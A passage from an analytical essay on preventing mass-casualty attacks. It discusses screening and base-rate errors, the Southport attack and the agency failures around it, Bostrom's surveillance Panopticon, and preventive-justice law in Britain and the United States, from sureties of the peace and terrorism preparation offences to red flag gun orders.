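Taipale (2007), a specialist in technology policy, replied to them a month later, telling a Senate committee that counterterrorism needed predictive tools. The National Research Council took a middle position. It concluded that automated identification of terrorists was neither feasible nor desirable, and that nobody should be arrested or searched solely because of a data-mining result. But it thought that searching for patterns from past plots could help investigators decide where to look. Such searches might also force terrorists to abandon familiar methods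 for untried ones.

The council was more sceptical about reading intentions from people's bodies and behaviour. It found good scientific support for detecting simple emotions, weak support for detecting deception and none for detecting terrorist intent. In 2013 the Government Accountability Office reported that the airport security agency had spent about $900 million on officers trained to spot suspicious behaviour, with no good evidence that the method worked.

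Modern AI models can read messages and documents, which older systems mostly could not. For the second test, they could review 100,000 files in the time a detective takes to review a few. But there would still be few real plots to learn from, and a model that reads the same files again may repeat its mistakes.

Most of the public evidence on AI screening concerns dangers more common than mass killings. Many American schools use software that scans pupils' accounts for signs of violence or self-harm. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that one such system, Gaggle, had raised more than 1,200 alerts in ten months in Lawrence, Kansas, and that officials considered almost two-thirds of them non-issues. That is a far better rate than one correct name in 1,000, largely because distressed teenagers are much more common than mass killers. There seems to be no published trial of whether AI can identify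 future attackers.

AI companies already face the harder version of the problem with their own customers. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025. If software wrongly flagged one user in 100,000 as a possible killer, staff would have to review about 8,000 innocent people. Even a correct flag may not prevent an attack, as in the Tumbler Ridge case.

### How plots come to light

In *Building on Clues* (2010), Kevin Strom and colleagues examined 86 foiled and completed terrorist plots against American targets from 1999 to 2009. More than 80 per cent of the foiled plots came to light because police officers or members of the public had noticed something.

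Mass surveillance contributed little in the cases that outsiders could check. Peter Bergen and colleagues (2014), at the New America Foundation, studied 225 people whom the United States had accused of terrorism since 2001. Most of the investigations began with tips, informants or targeted intelligence work. The National Security Agency's bulk collection of American telephone records started at most 1.8 per cent, or about four. Secret successes might raise that figure, though officials had a strong incentive to reveal them while Congress was debating the programme.

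Some attackers are found by luck. In December 1999 a customs inspector in Washington State thought a driver arriving by ferry from Canada seemed nervous. Officers searched his car and found explosives that he meant to use at Los Angeles airport. In 2001 and 2009, men with bombs hidden in their clothing got onto airliners bound for the United States. The bombs failed, and passengers and crew overpowered the men.

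These records can't provide a reliable interception rate because they omit plots that were abandoned or never discovered, and include plots that might never have existed without the police. Human Rights Watch (2014) estimated that an informant had played an active part in the plot in almost 30 per cent of American terrorism convictions after 2001.

Lone attackers are hard to infiltrate, but many tell someone else that they intend to do harm, in conversation, in writing or online. Researchers call this *leakage*. The Secret Service and the Department of Education (2002) studied 37 American school attacks and found that in 81 per cent of them at least one other person had known of the attacker's plan. Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert (2014) studied 119 lone-actor terrorists and found that 64 per cent had told family or friends that they intended to engage in terrorism. In the FBI study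 of 63 active shooters, 56 per cent had leaked their intent.

In 54 per cent of the cases in the FBI study, someone noticed worrying behaviour and did nothing, and in 41 per cent someone told the police. Better reporting could prevent some attacks, but it could not prevent close to 99.4 per cent of them by itself, because 44 per cent of the shooters had not leaked their plans. Nobody knows whether a person planning to release a disease would be more or less likely to leak theirs.

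Leakage also has a base-rate problem, since many people make threats and very few carry them out. Threat assessment is a method for identifying those few. A team from a school, the police and the health services looks at what a person has said, whether he has the means and a plan, and what is going wrong in his life, and then tries to help or restrain him. Dewey Cornell and colleagues (2004) tested it on 188 threats in Virginia schools. The teams judged about 70 per cent to be passing outbursts, and as far as the researchers could tell, no pupil carried out a violent threat. The study shows that schools can deal with most threats calmly, but not that the method prevented an attack, because probably none of the 188 threats would have led to one anyway.

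### The Southport attacker

On 29 July 2024, a 17-year-old with a knife killed three girls and injured ten other people at a children's dance class in Southport, in north-west England. The Southport Inquiry (2026) lists years of warnings. In October 2019, when the attacker was 13, he told a children's helpline that he wanted to kill a pupil who he said had bullied him. He admitted to the police that he had taken a knife to school about ten times, and the school expelled him.

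His next school caught him researching American school shootings. On 5 December 2019 it referred him to Prevent, the British programme for stopping people from being drawn into terrorism. Six days later he went back to his old school with a hockey stick and a kitchen knife, looking for the boy he wanted to kill, and attacked another pupil instead. Prevent closed the case in January 2020 because its officers saw no terrorism concern and other agencies were involved. The school referred him again in February 2021, over posts praising the Libyan dictator Qaddafi, and in April 2021, after he viewed material that staff thought was related to an attack at London Bridge. Prevent closed both cases within about two weeks.

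On 17 March 2022 the police found him on a bus with a knife. He told them that he had wanted to stab someone and had thought about poison. Two probationary constables, who knew little of his history, treated the episode as a mental health problem and did not arrest him. The inquiry concluded that an arrest would probably have led to a search of his home, where officers would have found seeds for making the poison ricin and an al-Qaeda manual.

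People noticed him repeatedly, but the later stages of interception failed. The inquiry's most important finding is that no agency took responsibility for the danger he posed to others. Each passed him on in what the inquiry calls an "inappropriate merry-go-round of referrals, assessments, case-closures and 'hand-offs'". Information also got lost between agencies. In March 2020 a youth justice worker rated his risk of serious harm as medium, apparently without knowing that he had said he meant to use his knives. By December the rating was low. His last school did not open the records from his previous one until after the attack.

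The inquiry also criticises agencies for failing to look at what he did online and for using his autism to excuse his behaviour, though it warns against drawing any general link between autism and violence. In the final week, his parents learned that he was collecting weapons and still intended an attack. They told nobody because they did not want the authorities to take him into care or custody. A government that loses nuclear material has a similar incentive to conceal the loss.

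The Southport Inquiry considers it highly likely that proper arrangements from December 2019 would have prevented the attack. This is easier to see in hindsight. Prevent received 6,287 referrals in the year to March 2020, and Channel, its panels of local agencies, took on 697 people. A rule strict enough to catch this boy would also have caught others who were never going to kill anyone, and the inquiry does not estimate how many. The Police Foundation's *The Southport Inquiry* says there is no single view on whether the case was unique, but it has enough in common with others to make reform urgent.

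Taking a case on is no guarantee either. *Lessons for Prevent*, a 2025 review by Lord Anderson, also covers the man who murdered the MP David Amess in 2021. His school had referred him in 2014, and a Channel panel had accepted him. According to the Home Office's *Letter from Home Secretary to Timothy Jacques* (2026), Prevent has used a single new assessment framework since September 2024, which is meant to make such decisions more consistent. The inquiry wants one agency to be responsible for dangerous young people and one risk assessment that every service can use. (The next section covers proposals for new offences.)

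### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom imagines a state that monitors everyone, so it can find plotters without waiting for someone to report them. In his High-tech Panopticon, named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could watch every cell, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. The name is deliberately Orwellian. The tag's cameras and microphones send encrypted recordings to computers, where AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the recording and may question the wearer or send a drone or the police. Software blurs intimate body parts, and other people and machines watch the officers to prevent abuse. The section "Whether weak deterrence justifies preventive policing" discusses the danger of abuse.

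Bostrom suggests that if the price of monitoring fell to about US$140 a person a year, the world could monitor everyone for less than 1 per cent of its output. He assumes this price and does not estimate what the system would cost now. For 8.2 billion people, it comes to about $1.15 trillion a year, just under 1 per cent of world output in 2025 at market exchange rates. He thinks the system might save money by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes.

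False alarms could change the cost considerably. If the software wrongly flagged each person once every 1,000 days and an officer needed ten minutes to deal with each alarm, the system would need about 170,000 officers on duty each day. If it flagged each person once every ten days, it would need 17 million.

Bostrom also mentions cruder measures for a state that lacks such a system. It might jail anyone with more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. He expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Relying on the single test described above would fall well short even of that standard, because it would mean jailing about 1,000 innocent people for every plotter. Milder options are to tag only people on a list of worrying individuals, or to keep people under weak suspicion away from dangerous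 materials and equipment.

According to Bostrom, whether any of these could work depends on three features of the weapon, one of which is *how long the preparation takes*. Suppose that the police have a 20 per cent chance of noticing a plot each month. They would notice 36 per cent of two-month plots, 93 per cent of one-year plots and 99.4 per cent of plots lasting about two years. If someone could make the weapon in an afternoon, only constant monitoring would leave time to act.

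Another factor is *how visible the preparation is*. Recruiting accomplices and buying unusual equipment leave traces that others can report. Kaczynski made his bombs by hand and left very few. A tag that recorded everything would make even his work visible, provided he wore it and the software interpreted the recordings correctly.

The last is *whether the preparation looks different from lawful work*. In the easy nukes story, a battery and a sheet of glass would be innocent in almost any house, but the way they were arranged might not be. In biology the problem is worse, because a scientist developing a vaccine and a scientist planning an attack may do much the same things for months. Closer surveillance then produces more recordings of ambiguous behaviour, and the observer still has to judge intent, which the National Research Council found very difficult.

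For this reason, Bostrom sees some value in screening the people who work in certain laboratories, at least while a dangerous technique remains difficult. American institutions already have to assess employees who would have access to dangerous germs, and federal agencies vet these employees too. He notes that an attacker can look for a country with looser rules, and that the controls focus on samples of germs although information and technology are increasingly the greater worry. Screening can also clear the wrong person. Bruce Ivins, if he was guilty, already worked in a government laboratory.

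## The law's shift from punishing harm to preventing it

Preventive justice lets the state restrict or punish someone who is planning a killing, for example, even if he has not yet done anything that the ordinary criminal law forbids. The idea is centuries old, but governments have relied on it much more since the 1990s.

### Sureties of the peace

In the last volume of his *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1769), the English judge William Blackstone wrote that he thought preventive justice better in every way than "punishing justice". His main example was the surety of the peace. A magistrate with good reason to expect that a man would hurt someone could make him promise money to the Crown and find friends who would promise money too. They all had to pay only if he broke the peace within the agreed time. A man who could find no such friends went to jail.

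The surety was a threat, so it worked best on people with something to lose, though it also gave the friends of the man it bound a reason to watch him. Blackstone acknowledged that the man had committed no crime and that the magistrate acted only on suspicion.

English magistrates still have this power, called binding over, which they trace to a statute of 1361. In the 1990s a court bound over two hunt saboteurs, Joseph Hashman and Wanda Harrup, who had tried to distract foxhounds. They had to be of good behaviour for a year or lose £100. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 1999 that the order was too vague for anyone to know in advance what it forbade, because English law defined bad behaviour as whatever most citizens would think wrong.

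The Oxford lawyers Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner trace the history of the state's preventive powers in *Preventive justice* (2014) and look for principles to limit them. They cover civil orders, preventive offences, detention of the dangerous and counter-terrorism, which lawyers had usually studied separately. Chalmers (2015) explains in *Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner, Preventive Justice* that this is difficult partly because theories of criminal law were built for a state that responds to crime, and fit badly when the state tries to prevent it, sometimes through the civil courts.

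The main forms differ in what the state has to show.

| Form | What the state has to show | What it can then do |
|---|---|---|
| **Attempt** | He meant to commit a crime and had begun to carry it out | Punish him |
| **Conspiracy** | He agreed with someone else to commit a crime | Punish him |
| **Preparatory offence** | He meant to commit a crime and did something to get ready | Punish him |
| **Possession offence** | He had a forbidden thing, or an ordinary thing for a forbidden purpose | Punish him |
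| **Civil order** | He is probably dangerous, often to a lower standard of proof than a conviction needs | Restrict him, and punish him if he breaks the restrictions |
| **Detention for dangerousness** | He is likely to do serious harm | Hold him until he seems safe |

### How early a crime can begin

In English law an attempt requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory". In 1994 a teacher found Gary Geddes in the boys' toilets of a school in Brighton, where he had no reason to be. He ran away, leaving a rucksack that contained a large kitchen knife, rope and masking tape. A jury convicted him of attempted false imprisonment, but the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 1996 because he had never approached a pupil. Many American states allow a conviction for attempt at an earlier stage, requiring only a "substantial step" towards the crime.

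Conspiracy law applies earlier, once two people agree to commit a crime. It does not cover someone who plans alone, so the older law was weakest against the lone attackers who worry Bostrom.

Section 5 of Britain's Terrorism Act 2006 made it a crime, punishable by up to life imprisonment, to do anything in preparation for an act of terrorism that one intends to commit or help with. The preparation can be as ordinary as buying a train ticket. Prosecutors don't have to show that the plotter had chosen a target or a date, so the case depends almost entirely on proving intent.

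In April 2017 armed police arrested Khalid Ali, who was carrying three knives, near Parliament. He had not yet attacked anyone, and a court might have found it hard to call his actions an attempt. A jury convicted him of preparing terrorist acts, and of possessing explosives in Afghanistan, where he had made bombs. The judge gave him a life sentence with a minimum of 40 years.

According to Jonathan Hall's *Independent Review on Classification of Extreme Violence Used in Southport Attack* (2025), this kind of early intervention is the real purpose of the legal definition of terrorism. Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws for the government, describes the aim as "to catch, deter, or incapacitate the attacker before he has acted". The definition gives the police extra powers before an attack, but it does not make a terrorist murder a separate crime, since the law prosecutes every murder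 as murder.

American law also punishes people for helping terrorists, even if no attack has taken place, through the material-support offences described in "Deterring suppliers, helpers and host states". Chief Justice John Roberts called the offence of supporting a designated group "a preventive measure" in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). By six votes to three, the court accepted that even teaching such a group peaceful methods could free its resources for violence and make it look more legitimate. Roberts did not require firm proof of the link, because the government was trying to prevent harm that had not happened yet. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought the government had not shown how teaching people to petition the United Nations would help anyone commit a terrorist attack.

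This deference, though understandable, could justify punishing almost any contact with a banned group. Britain's recent arrest figures show that such laws can apply well beyond people planning attacks. The Home Office's *Counter-terrorism disruptive powers report 2025* (2026) counts 3,034 terrorism-related arrests in Great Britain in 2025, up from 250 in 2024. Of these, 2,779 concerned support for Palestine Action, a protest group that the government banned under terrorism law in July 2025 after its members damaged military aircraft. The other 255 were close to the previous year's total.

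### Possessing germs and poisons

Possession offences let the state act on dangerous materials without proving exactly what someone meant to do with them. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio microbiologist with links to a white supremacist group, ordered plague bacteria by post from a commercial supplier. Possessing them was not in itself a federal crime, so prosecutors charged him over the false statements he had made to get them. He received probation.

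Until 2001, federal law covered people who had germs or toxins for use as a weapon, so prosecutors needed evidence of that purpose. That year Congress made it an offence to possess them in a type or quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies, with a maximum sentence of ten years. The new offence can be used against a lone attacker who has told nobody his plans. It works because few people have an innocent reason to keep germs or toxins of that kind at home.

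The rule can still catch the wrong person. In 2004 Steven Kurtz, an art professor in Buffalo, New York, called emergency services when his wife died of heart failure. Officers noticed laboratory equipment he used to make art about biotechnology, and federal agents investigated him for bioterrorism. His bacteria were harmless. A grand jury charged him only with fraud over how he had obtained them, and a judge dismissed the case in 2008.

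Britain's Biological Weapons Act 1974 forbids anyone to make or keep biological agents or toxins without a peaceful justification, and the maximum sentence is life. The Southport attacker was guilty under this act because he had made ricin from castor beans he bought online. In October 2026 the government began consulting on a rule that would make it a crime to sell these beans to anyone without a licence, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. Gardeners would lose easy access to an ornamental plant, but that is a small burden compared with watching everyone who might want to poison someone.

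### Detention and control without a conviction

After the attacks of September 2001, the British government wanted to deport some foreign terrorist suspects but could not, because they might face torture at home. Parliament allowed the home secretary to hold them indefinitely without trial, and the government detained fewer than 20 people this way.

In *A v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled by eight to one that the power to detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial breached human rights law. The judges noted that some of the threat came from British citizens, whom the power did not cover. The detainees could also leave for any country that would accept them, and two had done so. Letting them go somewhere as near as France was hard to reconcile with the claim that they were too dangerous to be at liberty. Lord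 Hoffmann wrote that the real threat to the life of the nation came "not from terrorism but from laws such as these".

British courts cannot strike down an act of Parliament, so the law remained in force after the ruling. Parliament let the power lapse in 2005 and replaced it with control orders, which could apply to British citizens too. The home secretary could impose curfews, electronic tags, and limits on visitors and phone use. The government put 52 people under control orders over about six years, and seven of them absconded. In 2007 the Lords ruled that an 18-hour daily curfew amounted to unlawful detention. Two years later they ruled that the government must tell a suspect enough of the case against him for him to answer it, even when the evidence is secret.

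Terrorism prevention and investigation measures (TPIMs) replaced control orders from 2012. They were milder at first, with overnight curfews, a two-year limit and no power to move someone to another town. Two men soon absconded, and Parliament restored the power to relocate people in 2015. In 2021 it extended the limit to five years and lowered the standard of proof, so that the home secretary needs only a reasonable belief that someone has been involved in terrorism. TPIMs restrict people who are already under suspicion. They depend on the suspect's fear of prison if he breaks the rules, and on police being close enough to stop him if that doesn't deter him.

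Other laws keep convicted people locked up because of what they might do next. Leroy Hendricks had sexually abused children over several decades. In 1994, as he was about to leave prison, Kansas asked a court to confine him under a new law on sexually violent predators. He told the court that only his death would be sure to stop him abusing children again. In *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997), the Supreme Court allowed the confinement by five votes to four. It held that the confinement was civil and not a punishment, so Kansas was not punishing him twice or applying a penalty retroactively. Breyer, again dissenting, thought it looked like punishment because Kansas had given Hendricks no treatment for his disorder.

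The ruling allows the state to confine people it considers dangerous only if they have a mental abnormality that makes self-control difficult, and the court said in 2002 that the difficulty must be serious. A calm fanatic who has thought carefully about killing a million people wouldn't qualify.

From 2005, a broader scheme in England let judges give serious offenders an indefinite sentence for public protection. After a minimum term, prisoners had to convince a parole board that they were safe to release. The government expected the sentence to affect about 900 prisoners, but courts imposed it more than 8,700 times. Many prisoners could not show that they were safe because the courses they needed had no places. Parliament abolished the sentence in 2012, but not for those already serving it. In 2025, about 1,000 people who had never been released on licence were still in prison.

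Usman Khan's case illustrates the opposite mistake. He pleaded guilty to a section 5 offence, and in 2012 a judge gave him one of these indefinite sentences. The Court of Appeal replaced it with a fixed term the next year, and he was released automatically in December 2018, wearing an electronic tag. In November 2019 he killed two people at Fishmongers' Hall in London, at an event about rehabilitating prisoners. A parole board might have kept him in prison, but it would also have kept many people there who posed no such danger.

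### Red flag orders

An American "red flag" law lets a judge order the police to take away a person's guns because he seems likely to shoot himself or someone else, even if he has committed no crime. The police, and in many states relatives, can ask for a temporary order, which the judge may grant without hearing from the owner. A full hearing follows, usually within a few weeks, and the final order typically lasts a year. Connecticut passed the first such law in 1999, and more than 20 states now have one.

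Red flag orders have a distant ancestor in the sureties Blackstone described. In *United States v. Rahimi* (2024), the Supreme Court relied partly on surety laws when it upheld a federal ban on guns for people under certain domestic-violence orders. Because judges now look for historical precedents when they assess gun laws, the ruling makes red flag laws easier to defend, though it did not decide whether they are constitutional.

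A red flag order takes away the owner's gun, so it does not depend on his fear of punishment. It is a partial form of incapacitation that leaves him otherwise free, and it works only if he can't easily get another gun.

The best evidence on gun-removal laws concerns suicide. Jeffrey Swanson and colleagues (2017) studied 762 gun removals in Connecticut from 1999 to 2013. Twenty-one of the people whose guns were removed later killed themselves. Most suicide attempts with a gun are fatal, unlike most attempts by other means, so the researchers could estimate how many more of these people would have died if they had kept their guns. They estimated that the law saved one life for every 10 to 20 removals. In a 2024 study of 4,583 people in four states, Swanson's group estimated one life saved for every 17 to 23 orders. At one in 17, that is about 270 lives.

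The estimates depend on assuming that people who lost their guns and attempted suicide another way would otherwise have used a gun. Studies of whole states avoid this assumption, but their results are more mixed. Aaron Kivisto and Peter Phalen (2018) compared Indiana and Connecticut with combinations of other states whose earlier trends were similar. Gun suicides in Indiana fell by 7.5 per cent in the ten years after its law. In Connecticut they fell by 13.7 per cent once the police began to use the law more often, but other suicides rose enough to cancel out the fall.

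Mass shootings are harder to study. Garen Wintemute and colleagues (2019) described 21 California cases in which a judge had issued an order after someone seemed to threaten a mass shooting. None of the threatened shootings took place, but the researchers rightly did not claim that the orders had prevented them. If each person had a one in 20 chance of attacking without an order, there was still a 34 per cent chance that none of the 21 would have done so. If the chance were above about one in seven, the absence of attacks would be surprising unless the orders had some effect, but threats rarely lead to attacks that often.

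April Zeoli and colleagues (2022) collected 6,787 petitions for extreme risk protection orders from six states and found that 662 of them, about 10 per cent, involved a threat to kill at least three people. The orders are therefore reaching people who threaten mass killing, but finding out whether they prevent attacks would require a comparison group. If one in 100 people who make such threats would go on to attack, and an order halved that risk, an experiment would need about 4,700 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. That is about 9,400 people in total, roughly 14 times as many as Zeoli's team found, and no judge would agree to leave a randomly chosen half of them armed.

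Claims about attacks that never happened are hard to verify. Hall quotes MI5, Britain's domestic security service, as saying that it and the police disrupted 43 late-stage attack plots between March 2017 and October 2024. Some of these would surely have killed people, but nobody knows how many would have failed. Officials who want more powers tend to count them all as attacks prevented. Evidence about suicide is useful here because many mass shooters are suicidal. A law that reliably reduces gun deaths among people in crisis may prevent some mass shootings too, but the suicide evidence can't be used to estimate how many.

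Even a good law has no effect if officials don't use it. In March 2020 the police in Indianapolis took a shotgun from Brandon Hole, aged 18, after his mother warned them that he might try to make officers shoot him. Prosecutors did not ask a judge for a red flag order, and Hole legally bought two rifles later that year. In April 2021 he killed eight people at a FedEx warehouse.

### Planning a mass killing without a cause

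The Southport attack exposed a gap between terrorism law and the rest of the criminal law. Under British law, violence counts as terrorism only if the attacker means to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause, and prosecutors could find no such cause in this case. The judge who sentenced the attacker to at least 52 years accepted this, but said his crimes were as serious as terrorist murders. Hall's review lists ten other lone attackers who used or threatened extreme violence but whom prosecutors did not treat as terrorists.

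Ministers considered widening the definition of terrorism. Hall advised against this because so many powers depend on the definition, including detention for up to 14 days before charge and border searches without suspicion. If "extreme violence" counted as terrorism, people who shared violent war footage might be guilty of encouraging terrorism, and those who helped to organise football hooliganism might face TPIMs. He recommended a separate offence, modelled on section 5. It would apply to anyone who intended to kill two or more people and did anything to prepare for it, and would carry a maximum sentence of life.

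Yvette Cooper, then home secretary, accepted the idea in July 2025. She told the BBC that planning a mass attack should be "taken as seriously as terrorism", according to BBC News' *New criminal offence to target violence-obsessed suspects earlier*. Her successor, Shabana Mahmood, promised in April 2026 to legislate when Parliament had time. The King's Speech of May 2026, which sets out the government's plans for the year, confirmed the promise, and Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 14th May 2026* lists a National Security Bill among the measures to follow. In July 2026 the UK government still said it would create the offence. The UK Parliament's *National Security (State Threats) Bill* (2026), which began its passage in June, is a separate measure that deals with organisations working for foreign powers.

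Mahmood overstated the gap in the law when she told the Commons, in the UK government's *Oral statement to Parliament*, that there was "no crime on the statute book" for planning an attack without an ideology. Two people who plan a massacre together are guilty of conspiracy to murder. A person planning alone may be guilty of possessing explosives, an illegal gun or a poison. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has since created an offence of possessing a blade with intent to use unlawful violence. The law still doesn't cover a lone planner who has nothing illegal, such as a man with a diary, a list of victims and plans to hire a lorry.

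It was already a terrorism offence for the Southport attacker to possess the al-Qaeda manual he kept at home, and he was later convicted of it. A new offence of planning a massacre could have helped only if the officers who found him with a knife in 2022 had thought to use it. But it might have made them take him more seriously, because the law would have recognised such planning as a specific crime.

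The offence would also be hard to prove. In a terrorism case, an ideology helps to show that an ordinary purchase was part of a plan. Without one, prosecutors would rely on private writing and online boasts, and Hall warns that "online rhetoric rarely reflects offline intentions". In the year to March 2024, Prevent received 162 referrals about possible school massacres, and its panels took on 19 of them. Most of the other 143 were presumably harmless, but an offence that covers "any conduct" could be used against some of them if the police mistook a fantasy for a plan.

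The planned bill may go further. Counter Terror Business' *King's Speech includes security and policing measures* reports that it will also criminalise sharing material that "glorifies, trivialises" or normalises serious violence. That comes close to the restriction on expression that Hall wanted to avoid by leaving the definition of terrorism unchanged. Hall thinks gun control is Britain's main protection against school shooters, and that reliable 3D-printed guns would change the situation completely.

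Other people who deal with dangerous teenagers want clearer instructions more than new criminal offences. *Southport inquiry hears call for clearer council guidance* (Merrick, 2026) reports that in October 2026 councils asked the Southport Inquiry for guidance so that they would not have to decide whether a violent person was a potential terrorist. The inquiry's second phase, which opened in July, is examining how to deal with people who are obsessed with violence but have no ideology. Adrian Fulford, who chairs the inquiry, said such people "can be extremely difficult to identify", according to LBC's *Young people 'must be diverted from impulses that led to Southport attack'*.

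### Punishing people before they do harm

The oldest objection to preventive criminal law is that it punishes people who have hurt nobody. In its simplest form, this objection is too broad, because it would also rule out punishing a man who shoots at someone and misses. He has done something wrong, and so has a person who has decided to commit murder and started preparing for it.

A stronger objection to early arrest is that people change their minds. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 people begin preparing a killing, 88 give up along the way, and ten of the remaining 12 attack. If the police arrest all 100 at the start, they prevent ten attacks but imprison 90 people who would have hurt nobody. If they wait until the last stage, they imprison only two such people, but they may arrive too late to stop some of the ten. Waiting looks reasonable for an ordinary murder, but few people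 would want to wait if the weapon could kill millions.

The law can intervene before harm occurs and still give people a reason to stop. It could punish a first step with supervision or a short sentence and a later step with a long one. Many American states excuse someone who voluntarily abandons an attempt, though English law does not. Judges can vary sentences for preparing terrorist acts under section 5 of the Terrorism Act 2006, but the maximum is life even for an early step.

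Some critics argue that such laws are out of proportion to the danger. In Europe in 2016, a bad year, the average person's chance of dying in a terrorist attack was about one in 3.7 million. In *Why It Is Not Unreasonable to Fear Terrorism*, Eran Fish (2023) replies that risk per person is the wrong measure. If a gunman is about to fire one bullet into a crowd of 1,000 people, and 9,000 more people join the crowd, each person's risk falls by 90 per cent, but he will still kill someone. Fish adds that the state has a special duty to protect people from deliberate violence, a duty that European and German courts recognise. He is right that a low individual risk does not settle the matter. But the duty to protect people does not determine which measures are justified, and Fish leaves other objections to them open.

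Prediction is also unreliable, as the error rates in "Finding an attacker before the attack" show, and detention makes the mistakes hard to detect, because a harmless person in prison can't demonstrate that he would have been harmless outside. One of the few natural experiments came in 1966, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Baxstrom v. Herold* that New York had wrongly kept prisoners in secure hospitals after their sentences ended. The state had to move 967 patients, whom it had considered dangerous, to ordinary hospitals. Henry Steadman and Joseph Cocozza followed them for four years and found that only about 3 per cent had gone back to a secure hospital or prison, so the psychiatrists had been wrong about nearly all of them. Most were middle-aged by then and still under some care, so the result may not apply to a determined young man.

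### Detention in the name of punishment

Paul Robinson, an American criminal law professor, argued in *Punishing Dangerousness* (2001) that the United States already detained people for crimes they might commit, but disguised this as punishment for past crimes. He pointed to long sentences for repeat offenders, which are hard to justify by the seriousness of the latest crime. California's three strikes law imposes such sentences.

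Robinson thought that disguising preventive detention as punishment harmed both punishment and prevention. A prisoner who deserves five years but receives 25 suffers an injustice. The longer sentence is also a poor way to prevent crime, because a judge fixes its length at the start, when nobody knows how dangerous the prisoner will be in 20 years, and most people commit fewer crimes as they age. Robinson wanted the state to punish people only as much as they deserve and then, if it still had to hold someone, to do so openly, with regular reviews, decent conditions and no more restriction than necessary.

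An open system of preventive detention would probably have treated Khan better than the law did, since someone would have had to decide whether he was still dangerous before releasing him. But England's indefinite sentences had reviews too, and thousands of people stayed in prison because the reviewers feared making a mistake. Newspapers report on parole boards that release a killer, but rarely on those that keep a harmless man in prison. Any open system would face the same pressure.

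In *The Limits of the Preventive State* (1998), Harvard law professor Carol Steiker observed that courts had set detailed limits on how the state investigates and punishes crime, but had hardly begun to limit its other ways of preventing crime. Courts usually ask whether a measure is really punishment. If they decide it is not, as in *Kansas v. Hendricks*, most of the protections of a criminal trial no longer apply, and little else replaces them. Steiker wanted lawyers to treat the state's various preventive powers as one subject and ask what limits they need in their own right.

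In the control order cases, British judges limited curfews and required a fair hearing without calling the orders punishment. Ashworth and Zedner's *Preventive Justice* is a longer attempt to set limits on preventive powers. A power can be preventive and still need strong evidence, a time limit, a lawyer for the suspect and a judge who can end it.

### Paying the people restrained

Even a fair procedure will restrain some people who would never have hurt anyone. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick argued that those who gain from the restraint should compensate them. His example was a ban on driving by people who have epileptic seizures. The ban may be justified, but it makes the roads safer for everyone else by restricting people who have done nothing wrong, so the public owes them something towards the cost of getting around.

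He applied the principle to people predicted to be dangerous. The public might have to provide them with a pleasant place to live, fenced and guarded but with hotels and recreation. If it wasn't willing to pay for that, it would have to leave them free.

Compensation would also give the state a reason to be accurate. In the previous section, a single test of 100 million people flagged 99 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people. If the state detained them all and paid each $100,000 a year, compensation would cost about $10 billion annually, or $100 for every person in the country. A second, independent test that cut the list to about 200 people would reduce that to about $20 million. Without compensation, the state would have much less reason to pay for the second test.

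Nozick's scheme would pay plotters the same as innocent detainees, unless the state could tell them apart, in which case it would not need to detain the innocent. Money also can't give someone back the years he would have spent with his children. The American government's settlement with Steven Hatfill, whom it had wrongly suspected of posting the anthrax letters, is close to what Nozick had in mind, but it came after six years, and Hatfill had to sue for it.

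## Whether weak deterrence justifies preventive policing

Every country has murderers whom the threat of prison did not deter, and no country makes all its citizens wear cameras to stop them. So the failure of deterrence for some people does not by itself mean that the state must police everyone preventively. That conclusion also requires that the undeterred could do enormous harm, that enough of them have the means, that other safeguards would not stop them, and that the harm prevented would outweigh the burdens of the policing.

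These conditions fit into one inequality. Let *N* be the number of attempts that undeterred people with the means make each year, and *m* the share that would get past every other safeguard. Let *e* be the share of those that preventive policing would stop, *H* the harm from one successful attack, and *C* everything the policing costs, including lost liberty. The policing is worthwhile only if

*N* × *m* × *e* × *H* > *C*

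Weak deterrence raises only *N*. The left side could still be tiny if good vaccines brought *m* close to zero or if each attacker could kill only a few people.

At the price Bostrom assumes, his High-tech Panopticon would cost about $1.15 trillion a year. If a life is worth $10 million, a common American figure, that equals the value of 115,000 lives. Terrorists have recently killed fewer than 10,000 people a year, so stopping every terrorist attack would not justify the cost. But a catastrophe that killed 15 per cent of humanity, Bostrom's threshold for devastation, would mean about 1.2 billion deaths. Lowering the yearly chance of that by 0.01 percentage points would justify the cost.

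The harm of being watched is probably much larger than the monetary cost. Suppose it makes everyone's life 1 per cent worse. Across 8.2 billion people, that is equivalent to losing 82 million years of life each year, or about two million deaths if each death takes away 40 years. The system would then have to lower the yearly chance of catastrophe by about one in 600. Preventing a quarter of the roughly 450,000 homicides each year would be enough to justify a Panopticon's monetary cost. Hardly anyone proposes building one for that purpose, which suggests that people place a high value on not being watched.

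### Bostrom's conditional case

Bostrom does not claim that all these conditions hold. He says the reason for stronger surveillance is roughly proportional to the probability that the world is vulnerable, so someone who thinks this 1 per cent likely has about a tenth as much reason to support such surveillance as someone who thinks it 10 per cent likely.

His most persuasive point is that a government that waited for proof of the danger would be too late. Suppose a laboratory publishes a result, and a popular blogger then explains how anyone could use it to cause mass destruction. The state might have only days or hours to respond, but a reliable monitoring system would take years to build.

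One answer is to build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. Bostrom admits that this "turnkey totalitarianism" carries a risk even if nobody intends to activate it. He suggests requiring several independent bodies to agree before the system can operate, and limiting each official to the information they legitimately need.

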